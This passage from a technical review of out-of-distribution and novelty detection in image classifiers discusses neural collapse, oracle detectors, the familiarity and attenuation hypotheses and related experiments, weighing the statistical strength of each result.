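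A novel image with a large r and almost no s is much easier to detect. Its logits are all close to those of the central point μ, so no class stands out. *NECO* (2023) reports that OOD inputs tend to move toward this case as training goes on, with their features becoming more nearly perpendicular to the simplex of known classes. Its anomaly score is based on this observation. Collapse could therefore help or harm detection, depending on how much a novel image has in common with the known classes along those five directions.

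### Experiments on collapse and detection

Several experiments suggest that collapse helps detection. In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Haas, Yolland and Rabus divided each feature vector by its length, a step known as L2 normalisation. This made collapse happen earlier in training and improved detection. Their 2023 paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, reports competitive detection after only 60 epochs with a ResNet-18 and 100 with a ResNet-50. But normalisation also stops the network from lowering its loss by making its features longer, so the improvement may not be due to collapse.

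In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tried to control collapse directly. They used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes, took OOD inputs from eight other datasets, and scored them by energy. Across the layers of a single VGG17, greater collapse went with better OOD detection, with a correlation of 0.77. But layers also differ in depth, so this comparison can't separate the effect of collapse from the effect of depth.

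They then added two layers, called a projector, between the encoder and the classifier. They froze the projector's weights in a simplex arrangement to encourage collapse there, and added a loss term that kept the encoder's features spread out. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, an ordinary VGG17 accepted 95% of OOD images, and the modified one accepted 65%. For a ResNet-18, the figure fell from 97% to 70%. For a small vision transformer, it fell from 90% to 83%, although the transformer had become slightly less collapsed by the usual measure of variation within classes.

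Their tests of different projectors in the VGG17 make the role of collapse look less certain. In the table, lower values in the middle column mean tighter classes and therefore stronger collapse.

| Projector | Variation within classes | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Two frozen layers, L2 normalisation | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Same, without L2 normalisation | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| Trainable instead of frozen | 0.498 | 74.0% |
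| Wider | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.4% |

Normalising the features and freezing the projector each reduced variation within classes and improved detection. But the one-layer projector was slightly more collapsed than the two-layer one and detected far fewer OOD images. The wider projector was the most collapsed but didn't detect the most OOD images. Collapse may contribute to detection, but within-class variation alone doesn't predict it.

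To test how collapse affects the ability to tell novel classes apart, Harun and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the features to recognise the classes of the eight other datasets. With VGG17, the classifier got 42% of images wrong using the encoder's features and 66% wrong using the projector's, which were more collapsed. The projector therefore discarded much of what distinguishes novel classes from one another, even though its features were better for detecting that those classes were novel.

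*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) argues that tight clusters harm detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with and without CenterLoss, a loss term that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. A small detection network then combined Mahalanobis distance with two other measurements. The average AUROC over three kinds of OOD input was 0.9366 with CenterLoss and 0.9483 without it.

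This gap of 0.0117 comes from a single run of each version. When Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss using five random seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The version without CenterLoss scored just above that range, but Ray never repeated it, so chance could explain much of the difference.

The three kinds of OOD input were street-number photographs (SVHN), random noise, and images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. Ray used the first two to train the detection network as well as to test it. The SVHN images were different ones, 5,000 for training and 21,032 for testing, but the detector had still seen examples of what it would have to find. In practice this may not have mattered much. When Ray left SVHN out of the detector's training, in the version with CenterLoss, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.9222 instead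 of 0.9163. (The text of the paper describes a fall to 0.8914, which is the CIFAR-100 result in Ray's own table.)

The CIFAR-100 images are more informative because the detector had no examples of them. On these images, the AUROC was 0.8955 with CenterLoss and 0.9079 without it. This gap is about three times the standard deviation across seeds, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but this comparison also needs repeating.

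Even if Ray's result holds up, it wouldn't directly contradict the others. CenterLoss tightens the classes but doesn't space their means evenly, as full neural collapse does. The experiments also use different scores. Ray suggests that very tight clusters make the covariance matrix unreliable, which would harm a Mahalanobis score but not an energy score. None of these experiments held out classes from the dataset that supplied the known ones, so they don't show how collapse affects the hardest novel inputs, such as dogs that resemble known cats.

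### The domain feature collapse theorem

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical proof that training on images from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs, discards some of the information a detector needs. A classifier trained only on X-rays doesn't have to recognise that an image is an X-ray, so it may fail to detect that a photograph of a house number isn't one.

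The theorem treats an image x as two statistically independent parts. The class part determines the label y, and the domain part, x_d, determines the domain. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that A reveals about B. The features z must keep everything in the image that bears on the label. Among the features that do this, training is supposed to find the ones that minimise

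I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where β sets the value of predicting the label relative to the cost of keeping information. This is the information bottleneck, a theory of learning in which a network compresses its input as far as the task allows. The theorem's conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the features reveal nothing about the domain part.

A short version of the proof starts by splitting the information in the features:

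I(x; z) = I(z; y) + I(x; z | y)

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the label, and the second is any other information they carry about the image. The first is the same for all features that keep everything relevant to the label, so minimising the total means reducing the second to zero. The features then contain only the label, which is independent of the domain part.

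With six equally common classes, the features that remain carry about 2.6 bits, as in the argument at the start of this section. The theorem makes that argument precise, but it assumes the step most open to doubt, that training removes all unneeded information. The standard loss contains no I(x; z) term, so it doesn't penalize extra information. Weight decay and data augmentation encourage some compression, but nothing guarantees that it is complete. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that compression may be incomplete in practice.

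They cover partial compression with Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for a given amount of information. If half of all inputs come from a foreign domain and the features carry 0.5 bits about whether an image is foreign, any detector will misclassify at least 11% of inputs. At 0.1 bits, the minimum is 32%.

There is a gap between this result and the theorem, however, because Fano's inequality concerns information measured over a mixture of both domains, while training minimises loss over only one. An encoder can discard all variation within the training domain and still respond to images from outside it. In the insect example, b is 0 throughout training, so z carries no information about b there, whether v is 0 or 0.4. Yet a network with v = 0.4 responds strongly to an insect with b = 5.

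In experiments, detection failed only partly. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, diseased leaves and tissue samples, and held out a third of the classes in each. On average over ten of the datasets, a ResNet-50 that started from pretrained weights detected images from other domains with an AUROC of 0.87 using max softmax and 0.94 using Mahalanobis distance. Both scores would have been close to 0.5 if the domain information had vanished completely. But the features of the pretrained model DINOv2, without any further training, reached 0.996 on the same task, so some domain information was harder to use in the ResNet-50 than it should have been. Yang and colleagues note that they didn't measure mutual information, and that poor detection doesn't prove it is low.

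For held-out classes of the same dataset, the ResNet-50's AUROC was only 0.78 with either score. The theorem doesn't explain these errors, because held-out classes share the domain of the known ones. It also doesn't apply well to CIFAR-10, which Yang and colleagues count among the datasets that span several domains. The assumption of compression does carry over to the six-four test, but neural collapse doesn't confirm it. Features would contain only the label if they shrank to a single point per class, but real features just come close to a point, and mutual information doesn't depend on scale. Dividing every difference within a class by a thousand makes the cluster look like a point but keeps all of its information, at least until the differences become too small for the computer to represent.

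## How much information about novel classes the features still hold

An oracle detector, trained on labelled known and novel images, can measure how much information about novel classes the features still hold after training. Garrepalli and colleagues introduced the method to find out why novelty detectors fail. If the oracle succeeds where an anomaly score fails, the features contain information that the score doesn't extract. The problem may lie in the features if the oracle fails too.

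### The two oracles

Garrepalli and colleagues used 60% of the images of known classes to train a ResNet-34 and divided the rest equally between a validation set and a test set. They then added as many novel images as known ones to each of those two sets. Their oracle anomaly detector works as follows:

1. Train the network on the known classes in the ordinary way.
2. Run the validation images through it and record the 512 features of each one.
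3. Train a random forest on these features, with each image labelled as known or novel.
4. Compute the features of the test images, and use the forest's estimated probability that an image is novel as its anomaly score.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here 1,000. Each tree sorts images by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a feature is greater than 0.8, and the forest averages the results. The encoder was not trained on novel images, so the forest can use only the information that the encoder happens to pass on.

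Oracle representation learning changes the encoder as well. The researchers retrain the ResNet-34 to recognise all ten classes, then train a new forest on its features to separate the same six known classes from the four novel ones. This estimates how much information about the novel classes the architecture can retain when its training includes them. The researchers also run both oracles on CIFAR-100, with 80 known classes and 20 novel ones.

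| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit, ordinary features | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Forest, ordinary features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Forest, features retrained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, max logit's AUROC is 0.224 below a perfect score. Dietterich uses the oracles to divide this shortfall into three parts. The first, 0.129, is due to the scoring method, because the forest's AUROC is that much higher with the same features. Another 0.082, the gap between the two forests, is due to the features. The remaining 0.013 isn't recovered even with the retrained network. By this measure, more than half of the shortfall came from the scoring method, and the features still held a good deal of information about classes the network never had to recognise.

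The loss of 0.082 is probably an overestimate. Garrepalli and colleagues say the retrained network learned from all of the data, including the test images. It also had more images of the known classes than the original network did. Both differences could have raised its score of 0.987 for reasons unrelated to what the ordinary features had lost.

On CIFAR-100, the score accounts for a loss of 0.072 and the features for 0.020, which leaves 0.191 unexplained. Garrepalli and colleagues suggest that with more known classes, a novel image is more likely to share features with one of them, and the shared features may mask the novel ones. Another possible reason is that the networks were weak, since most of them classified only about 56% of known CIFAR-100 images correctly. If the retrained network is also weak, its small lead over the ordinary one doesn't show that the ordinary features kept nearly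 all the information about novel classes.

The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak by later standards. Vaze and colleagues' better-trained network scored 0.936 with max logit alone, beating the forest without any labels for novel images. That is only 0.064 short of a perfect score, so its scoring method can't be losing as much as 0.129. The forest's result applies to one encoder, and better encoders can exceed it.

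### A network that also reconstructs its input

If features lose information because classification doesn't need it, adding a task that does need it should help. Garrepalli and colleagues attached a decoder to the encoder and trained it to rebuild the image from the features. This hybrid network minimises

loss = classification loss + λ × reconstruction error

where the reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones, and λ sets how much it counts.

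On CIFAR-10, the forest's AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.983, almost as high as with the ordinary network retrained on all ten classes. Max logit's AUROC rose only from 0.776 to 0.787, which is within the ±0.026 interval around the original figure. The loss from scoring therefore grew from 0.129 to 0.196. On CIFAR-100, both increases were smaller, from 0.789 to 0.825 for the forest and from 0.717 to 0.724 for max logit.

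One likely reason is that, with six known classes, the logits depend on only about five directions in feature space. The decoder can use all 512 features, so information about texture or background may end up in directions that don't affect the logits. The forest can test every feature. An isolation forest can too, but it has no labels. It rates a point as anomalous if a few random cuts separate it from the rest, and it scored 0.491 on the hybrid features, no better than guessing.

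Dietterich cautions that the group tuned λ on labelled test data, so the choice used information about the novel classes and the hybrid results are somewhat optimistic. Tuning one number probably doesn't explain the forest's whole gain of 0.078, but it matters for anyone who wants to use the method. The chosen values were 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for CIFAR-100, and Dietterich saw no obvious way to set λ properly.

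### Useful and irrelevant directions on ImageNet

Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis on larger networks. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, on three sets of OOD images. ImageNet-OOD contains images of other classes from the larger version of ImageNet, Textures contains patterns such as stripes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals.

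Their oracle is linear. It scores each image by a weighted sum of its features, with weights fitted to labelled known and OOD examples, and they test it on images left out of the fitting. They then divide the shortfall of the Mahalanobis distance into three parts:

1 − M = (1 − O) + (O − P) + (P − M)

Here M is the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, O is the AUROC of the linear oracle, and P is the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance computed from only the most useful feature components. They attribute 1 − O to known and OOD images having indistinguishable features, and P − M to irrelevant features that add noise to the distance. The middle term, O − P, is the rest of the gap between M and a perfect AUROC of 1.

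To find the useful components, they apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the known and OOD features together. PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They keep the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gives the highest AUROC. This is also an oracle, because it uses the OOD images both to find the directions and to decide how many to keep.

Keeping only these components raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed almost all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear oracle. The features used to compute the distance already contained the necessary information, but irrelevant directions obscured it.

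Which directions are irrelevant depends on the kind of OOD image the detector has to find, so a practical detector can't simply copy this trick. With a small vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. Two existing methods meant to discount irrelevant directions using only known images gave the vision transformers little or no improvement.

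Li and colleagues call the 1 − O term irreducible, meaning no method based on the features can remove it. On ImageNet-OOD, the term still exceeded 5 points for the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data.

### Whether an oracle gives an upper bound

Garrepalli and colleagues make a similar claim when they describe the oracle's AUROC as an upper limit on what better scoring could achieve. In theory such a limit exists. For a given set of novel classes, no score computed from the features z can have a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio,

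A(z) = p(z | novel) / p(z | known)

which measures how much more common these features are among novel images than among known ones. But nobody knows these two distributions exactly. An oracle approximates the ratio with a particular kind of classifier and a limited number of examples, so it can fall well short of the true limit. Apart from sampling error, its AUROC is a minimum for the information in the features.

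An oracle's result can depend heavily on the type of classifier. Suppose again that mayflies form two clumps, at (8, 0) and (12, 0), and a novel species lies between them at (10, 0). Any weighted sum that depends on the first feature puts one clump above the novel species and the other below it, so a linear oracle can't rank the novel species against the mayflies any better than guessing. A decision tree separates them perfectly with cuts at 9 and 11 on the first feature. So the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible is irreducible only for linear scores. Dietterich noted that linear models could not easily use the extra information in the CIFAR features, which suggests that measuring this information with a linear oracle would have underestimated it.

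A forest can miss a difference spread thinly over hundreds of features, because each test in a tree usually uses just one feature. A weighted sum detects such a difference easily.

Even the choice of labels affects the results. Garrepalli and colleagues also trained multi-class forests, with a label for each known class and one label for all the novel classes. The table compares them with the two-label forests. "Yes-or-no loss" refers to a network trained to make a separate yes-or-no decision about each class.

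| Features | Max logit | Two-label forest | Multi-class forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, yes-or-no loss | 0.767 | 0.895 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, hybrid | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.803 |
| CIFAR-100, hybrid | 0.724 | 0.825 | 0.828 |

Both forests in a row use the same features, so they have the same information available. But in the first row, max logit's estimated loss is 0.128 with the two-label forest and only 0.019 with the multi-class forest. Someone who had run only the multi-class forest would have concluded that max logit extracts nearly all the information in the features. On CIFAR-100 the multi-class forest did slightly better, so neither version is always better.

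A high oracle score on new images is good evidence that the features contain the information, but a low one may only mean that the oracle was a poor fit. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) give a theory of why distance and logit scores fail on highly compressed features, but they don't claim that no other score could recover the signal.

High oracle scores also need checking, especially when the detectors score almost as well. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of OOD detectors for models that predict the properties of materials, compares a linear oracle with 15 detectors that use no OOD labels. To rule out overfitting, the researchers also trained each oracle on 100 random shufflings of its labels and checked whether the real labels gave a higher score. They blamed the detectors for poor results if the oracle scored at least 0.55 and beat the detectors' average by at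 least 0.05. Two tasks met both conditions, but neither did under a stricter definition of the gap. The CIFAR-10 gap of 0.129 is more convincing because it is larger and max logit was the best of the scores that Garrepalli and colleagues tried on those features.

### What a detector could find without labels

A perfect oracle score shows that the novel images are easy to pick out once someone has labelled them, but not that anything in the features marks them as novel. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an extreme case while testing a detector on documents. The test treated memos as the novel class, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference set of familiar documents contained them. A linear oracle separated the memos from the other documents with an AUROC of 1.000. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached only 0.555 and 0.634,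 as they should have, because the memos were familiar.

Balachandran then deliberately recreated the mistake with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 18 of 20 cases, the oracle was nearly perfect while the best detector without labels stayed below 0.65. This pattern never appeared in 20 matching cases where the reference set excluded the supposedly novel class. A classifier learns to separate its known classes, so an oracle can easily pick out any one of them, even if it is labeled as novel.

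The gap shrank but remained when the novel classes were really new. After Balachandran retrained the document network without memos, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937 and the oracle 0.985. Across 19 valid tests, the oracle scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. In the hardest test, with newsgroup posts about Mac hardware as the novel class, the oracle scored 0.882 and the detectors between 0.51 and 0.60. The oracle's advantage may not come entirely from labels, because in these tests it used 77 measurements of how the network responds when parts of it are switched off, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores used the ordinary features.

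An oracle's labels can also mark something other than novelty. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tried to find driving videos worth human review by flagging clips whose features were hard to predict. This gave an average precision of 0.29, barely above the 0.24 expected from random ranking. A linear classifier trained on labelled clips reached 0.50 with features from the same encoder. The researchers conclude that the features contain the signal but the novelty score fails to extract it. However, a reckless manoeuvre may be worth reviewing without being hard to predict, so a better measure of novelty might also have missed these clips.

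A simple calculation shows how much labels can be worth. Suppose that the known images form a round cloud in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The novel images form an identical cloud with its centre 3 units away. An oracle can learn from labels which direction separates the two, and scoring images along that direction gives

AUROC = Φ(3 / √2) ≈ 0.98

A detector without labels has no way to know the direction. If every direction is equally likely, the best available score is the distance from the centre of the known cloud. The squared distance averages 512 for known images and 521 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of about 32 in each group. The difference between a random novel value and a random known one therefore has mean 9 and standard deviation about 46, so

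AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / 46) ≈ 0.58

The features hold nearly all the information needed to separate the two clouds, but no score can do better than 0.58 on average without some information about the direction in which they differ.

Max logit reached 0.776 on Garrepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 features without any labels for novel images, so novel images tended to have lower top logits than known ones. The known classes alone determine which directions lower the logits, so a detector can use those directions without seeing any novel images. A better score could recover some of the remaining 0.129 if novel images also differ from known ones in other predictable ways.

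## Where novel images land and the familiarity hypothesis

To find out why novel images tend to have lower top logits than known ones, researchers have looked at where a trained network puts novel images and how strongly those images activate its features.

### Guyer's plot of the six-four split

In a 2021 lecture, Dietterich showed Alex Guyer's plot of the features of a DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Guyer reduced the network's 384 features to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours in the full feature space close together. The known images form six clusters. Many of the novel images lie near the centre of the plot, and others overlap the known clusters.

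Dietterich's explanation is that training had to separate the known classes to tell them apart, but nothing required it to separate the novel ones. A novel image's distance from the known classes is therefore useful, but the distance between two novel images is a poor guide to whether they belong to the same class.

If the plot is accurate, it also suggests why detection works only some of the time. Max logit should flag the novel images near the centre and miss many of those that overlap the known clusters.

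### What UMAP and t-SNE plots can show

No flat plot can preserve all the distances among points in 384 dimensions. The clearest analysis of what goes wrong concerns t-SNE, an older method with the same purpose. It first turns the distance dᵢⱼ between points i and j into a weight, which is larger when j is a close neighbour of i:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood around i, and the sum covers every point except i. The method then moves the points on the page until the weights computed from their positions match these weights as closely as possible.

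Adding the same number C to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE plot, because it multiplies the top of the fraction and every term in the sum below it by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. For example, suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109, which lowers the ratio of the distances from 3 to 1.04. t-SNE draws the same plot even though the clusters have almost vanished from the data.

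In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property to prove that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data with hardly any separation. They also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. A novel image that t-SNE plots among the cats may therefore be far from any cat in the full feature space.

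The proofs cover t-SNE and not UMAP, but Bergam and colleagues cite work by Chari and Pachter, who found that both methods severely distort genetic data. Such plots are better at suggesting which points are neighbours than at showing how far apart they are. The size of the gap between the centre and the clusters in Guyer's plot is therefore unreliable, but the plot is a reason to measure novel images in all 384 dimensions.

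### Feature norms and active features

The simplest such measurement is the norm ‖z‖, the length of the feature vector, which is large when many features respond strongly. Vaze and colleagues, cited by Dietterich and Guyer, found smaller norms for novel classes than for known ones. Dietterich and Guyer also cite Tack and colleagues, who had reported a similar difference in 2020.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the features of out-of-distribution (OOD) images gather around a single point. They locate this point by averaging the features of random-noise images, and treat inputs whose features are close to it as OOD. The point doesn't have to be the origin, so being close to it is related to having a small feature norm but isn't the same thing.

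One example is a network trained to recognise faces. The images closest to the point showed no face or only something resembling one. Low-quality photographs of faces lay further out, and high-quality ones lay furthest. Distance from the point therefore depended on how clearly an image showed what the network had learned to recognise, not only on whether it showed a face.

Novel images activate some of the learned features, but fewer than known images do. When Dietterich and Guyer counted active features on the six-four split, about 6 exceeded an activation of 1 for the average novel image, compared with about 10 for the average known image.

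The same pattern appeared when they trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes and tested on ten others. They also examined each feature's contribution to a logit, which is its activation times its weight. Among images that the network assigned to the same class, the novel ones produced smaller contributions for all ten classes.

Most features in that network were not specific to one class. Dietterich and Guyer called a feature active if it exceeded the 60th percentile of all activations on known images. Most features were active on 30% to 50% of known images, and none on fewer than 20%. A feature that responded to only one of the ten classes would be active on about 10%. Since the known classes share so many features, we would expect novel classes to activate some of them too.

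### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that detectors based on a classifier's logits succeed by "detecting the absence of familiar learned features rather than the presence of novelty". Suppose a detector trained on mayflies and stoneflies flags a beetle. According to the hypothesis, it does so because the features that respond to a mayfly's gills or a stonefly's tails are only weakly active. The beetle's hard wing cases play no part because the network never learned a feature for them.

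Dietterich and Guyer suggest that networks may detect only the kinds of variation that were present during training. They compare this with a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, in which kittens that grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines were afterwards almost blind to lines in the other direction.

### Blurring the object

Weak activations don't show which part of an image caused them. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks where the objects are. They blurred the object in each photograph, left the background alone, and compared the activations before and after. If a feature's activation changed, the feature had been responding to the object.

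They divided these features into four types. A presence feature becomes less active after blurring, so it responds to something visible on the object, while an absence feature becomes more active. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight in a given class's logit. Since weight decay keeps each feature's weights centred on zero, a negative weight lowers that class's logit relative to the others.

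The table gives their breakdown of the novelty score for one photograph, image 838.

| Feature type | Activation after blurring | Effect on the logit when active | Part of the novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Raises it | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Lowers it | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Raises it | Near zero |
| Negative presence | Falls | Lowers it | Near zero |

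Positive presence features account for about 85% of the total. They raise the logit when a familiar part is visible, so the score goes up when they respond weakly. Negative absence features lower the logit when the familiar part is missing. Both types therefore raise the score when something familiar is missing. A new kind of part would count as evidence against the class through negative presence features, which contributed almost nothing.

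One photograph is only an illustration, but Dietterich and Guyer also plotted the four components for all their novel images, and they consider the evidence strong. A weakness of the method is that a blurred patch is itself unusual, so some features may respond to the blur as well as to the loss of the object.

### Hidden objects

If detectors measure familiarity, hiding a known object should make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the same blurred photographs. With nothing blurred, the AUROC for separating known from novel classes was 0.671 (95% confidence interval 0.642 to 0.700). Blurring the objects in only the known images lowered it to 0.540 (0.509 to 0.571).

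Under the normal-curve assumptions used earlier for CIFAR-10, a detector that catches 95% of novel images would also flag about 85% of known images as novel before blurring and about 93% after. The detector was already poor before blurring, so its AUROC had less room to fall.

The test is also extreme, because blurring can remove nearly all of the object. If a person couldn't identify the object either, flagging the image may be the right decision. A more practical test would hide different fractions of the object and check whether the detector flags images that the classifier still labels correctly.

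### A familiar object beside a novel one

The hypothesis predicts the opposite error when a photograph contains both a familiar object and a novel one. The familiar object activates its usual features, which makes the top logit high, so the detector misses the novel object. For example, it could miss an unknown beetle because a mayfly is in the same picture.

Dietterich and Guyer did not test this prediction. Where such pictures are likely, they recommend first finding the objects and then scoring each one. This works only if the first step also finds objects of unknown classes. The six-four test can't reveal the problem, because each CIFAR-10 image has a single label and usually a single main object.

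### Adversarial changes

An adversarial attack alters an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to change a network's output. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could very easily raise at least one logit and so make a novel image look known. They thought an attacker might also be able to lower enough logits to make a known image look novel.

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested both predictions. They used Vaze and colleagues' VGG32 network for Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 novel classes. The simplest attack they tried changes every pixel by the same small amount ε:

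x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the attacker's objective L. The attacker can make an image look familiar by using the largest logit as L, or make it look novel by reversing the direction to reduce the logits.

Raising the logits was easy, and the attack could push the median top logit above the 99th percentile of the original scores. But when Enevoldsen and colleagues applied it to every image, known and novel, the AUROC changed fairly little because both groups' scores rose. Lowering the logits was harder, and the median never fell below the 1st percentile. Yet lowering them damaged the ranking more, because the scores of known images fell further than those of novel ones.

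The results were much worse when the attacker knew which images were novel and altered only those. The AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.12 with the one-step attack and to 0.01 with an attack that took many small steps. An AUROC of 0.01 means that if we pick one novel and one known image at random, the novel one scores as more familiar about 99% of the time.

These results come from one network and one split of one dataset. They confirm that logits are easy to raise, but they only modestly support the familiarity hypothesis, because adversarial attacks also work against ordinary classifiers and would probably succeed under most theories of how the detector works.

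### How the features could become weak

Two other accounts explain how novel images could end up with weak features in the first place. Huang and colleagues' explanation is based on the course of training. Before training, a network with random weights maps all images to nearly the same point. Each training step then moves the features F(x) of an image x at a rate

dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ

where gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image xₘ. The matrix Θ(x, xₘ) measures how much a change of weights that affects xₘ also affects x. If x has little in common with the training images in this sense, its features hardly move. This provides a mechanism for Dietterich's remark that nothing pulled the novel images out.

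*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) examines how unfamiliar inputs pass through a trained network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights that responds mainly to a small set of directions used by the training images. Unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. These constants tend to produce the best prediction possible without seeing the image, which for six equally common classes is a probability of one sixth for each.

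Kang and colleagues found that outputs moved towards this constant prediction on eight datasets, but not for adversarial inputs. They measured the shrinking signals on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images, both of which still belong to known classes. An image of a dog can share many feature directions with images of cats, so the signal from a novel class may shrink much less than the signal from a noisy image.

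Neither account conflicts with the familiarity hypothesis, because both describe how features come to respond weakly, and the hypothesis is about how a detector uses those weak responses.

### Weak features without novelty

A small norm can also mean that a known image is hard to recognise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) reports that the network's output vectors had significantly smaller norms for known images it misclassified than for those it classified correctly, with a similar pattern for OOD images. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) treats the norm as a measure of the classifier's confidence, separate from the content of the image. A logit is the norm of the feature vector z times a term that depends only on the direction of z, so scaling up z raises a positive logit without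 changing the predicted class.

This fits the familiarity hypothesis well, since a badly lit cat lacks familiar features just as a novel animal does. But both images get the same low score, so a weak response alone doesn't show that an image belongs to a novel class.

Novel images can also have larger feature norms than known ones. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that norms are often lower for unknown images, but that unrecognisable or adversarial images can still activate a network's filters. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the pattern of norms varies between models and sometimes violates the assumption behind norm-based detectors. The PostMax detector divides the top logit by the feature norm because its developers found larger norms for novel images than for known ones.

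### The attenuation hypothesis

Some of PostMax's developers later proposed a different explanation, the attenuation hypothesis. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that novel images often do produce unexpected activations, but that the classifier's small weights suppress them. For any given class, the classifier has low weights on many features that matter mainly for other classes, so a novel image that strongly activates one of these features barely changes that class's logit.

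The COSTARR paper illustrates this with 40 images of one ImageNet class and 40 novel images that the network confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the novel ones, but the features of the two groups looked different. The COSTARR score measures how similar an image is to the average image of its predicted class, using both the raw features and the features multiplied by the class's weights, and multiplies this similarity by a rescaled logit. The average score was 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the novel ones.

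Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the parts of the score separately. The table shows results for novel images from NINCO, a dataset built to exclude ImageNet classes. The measure, AUOSCR, is like AUROC but also requires the classifier to label known images correctly.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Raw features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
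| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

The full score was best for all three networks, but for the two newer ones the raw features had almost no advantage over the weighted features. If the weights obscured a lot of information about novelty, the gap should be larger. The gap is large for ResNet-50, but it is hard to interpret because the reduced versions also chose the class by similarity, so errors in labelling known images lowered their results.

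The similarity is a cosine, which ignores vector length, so good results from the raw features alone suggest that the pattern of activation matters as well as its strength. This narrows the familiarity hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because a novel image can have a large norm and still activate the features of its predicted class weakly.

Other, less direct evidence from *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis. For a network trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect as novel than noise was, presumably because they share strokes with digits. Almost any account based on similarity would also predict this result.

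### Sparse autoencoders

The features of a large network are hard to interpret individually because each one can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these things by rewriting each feature vector as a combination of a few items from a much longer list. It learns the list by being trained to reconstruct the original vectors.

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The autoencoder turns the transformer's 768 features into 7,680 sparse ones and keeps only the 128 most active for each image. The researchers averaged these over the training images of each class and called the most active ones the class's core features. Different classes had almost entirely different core features, with some overlap between similar classes such as breeds of cat.

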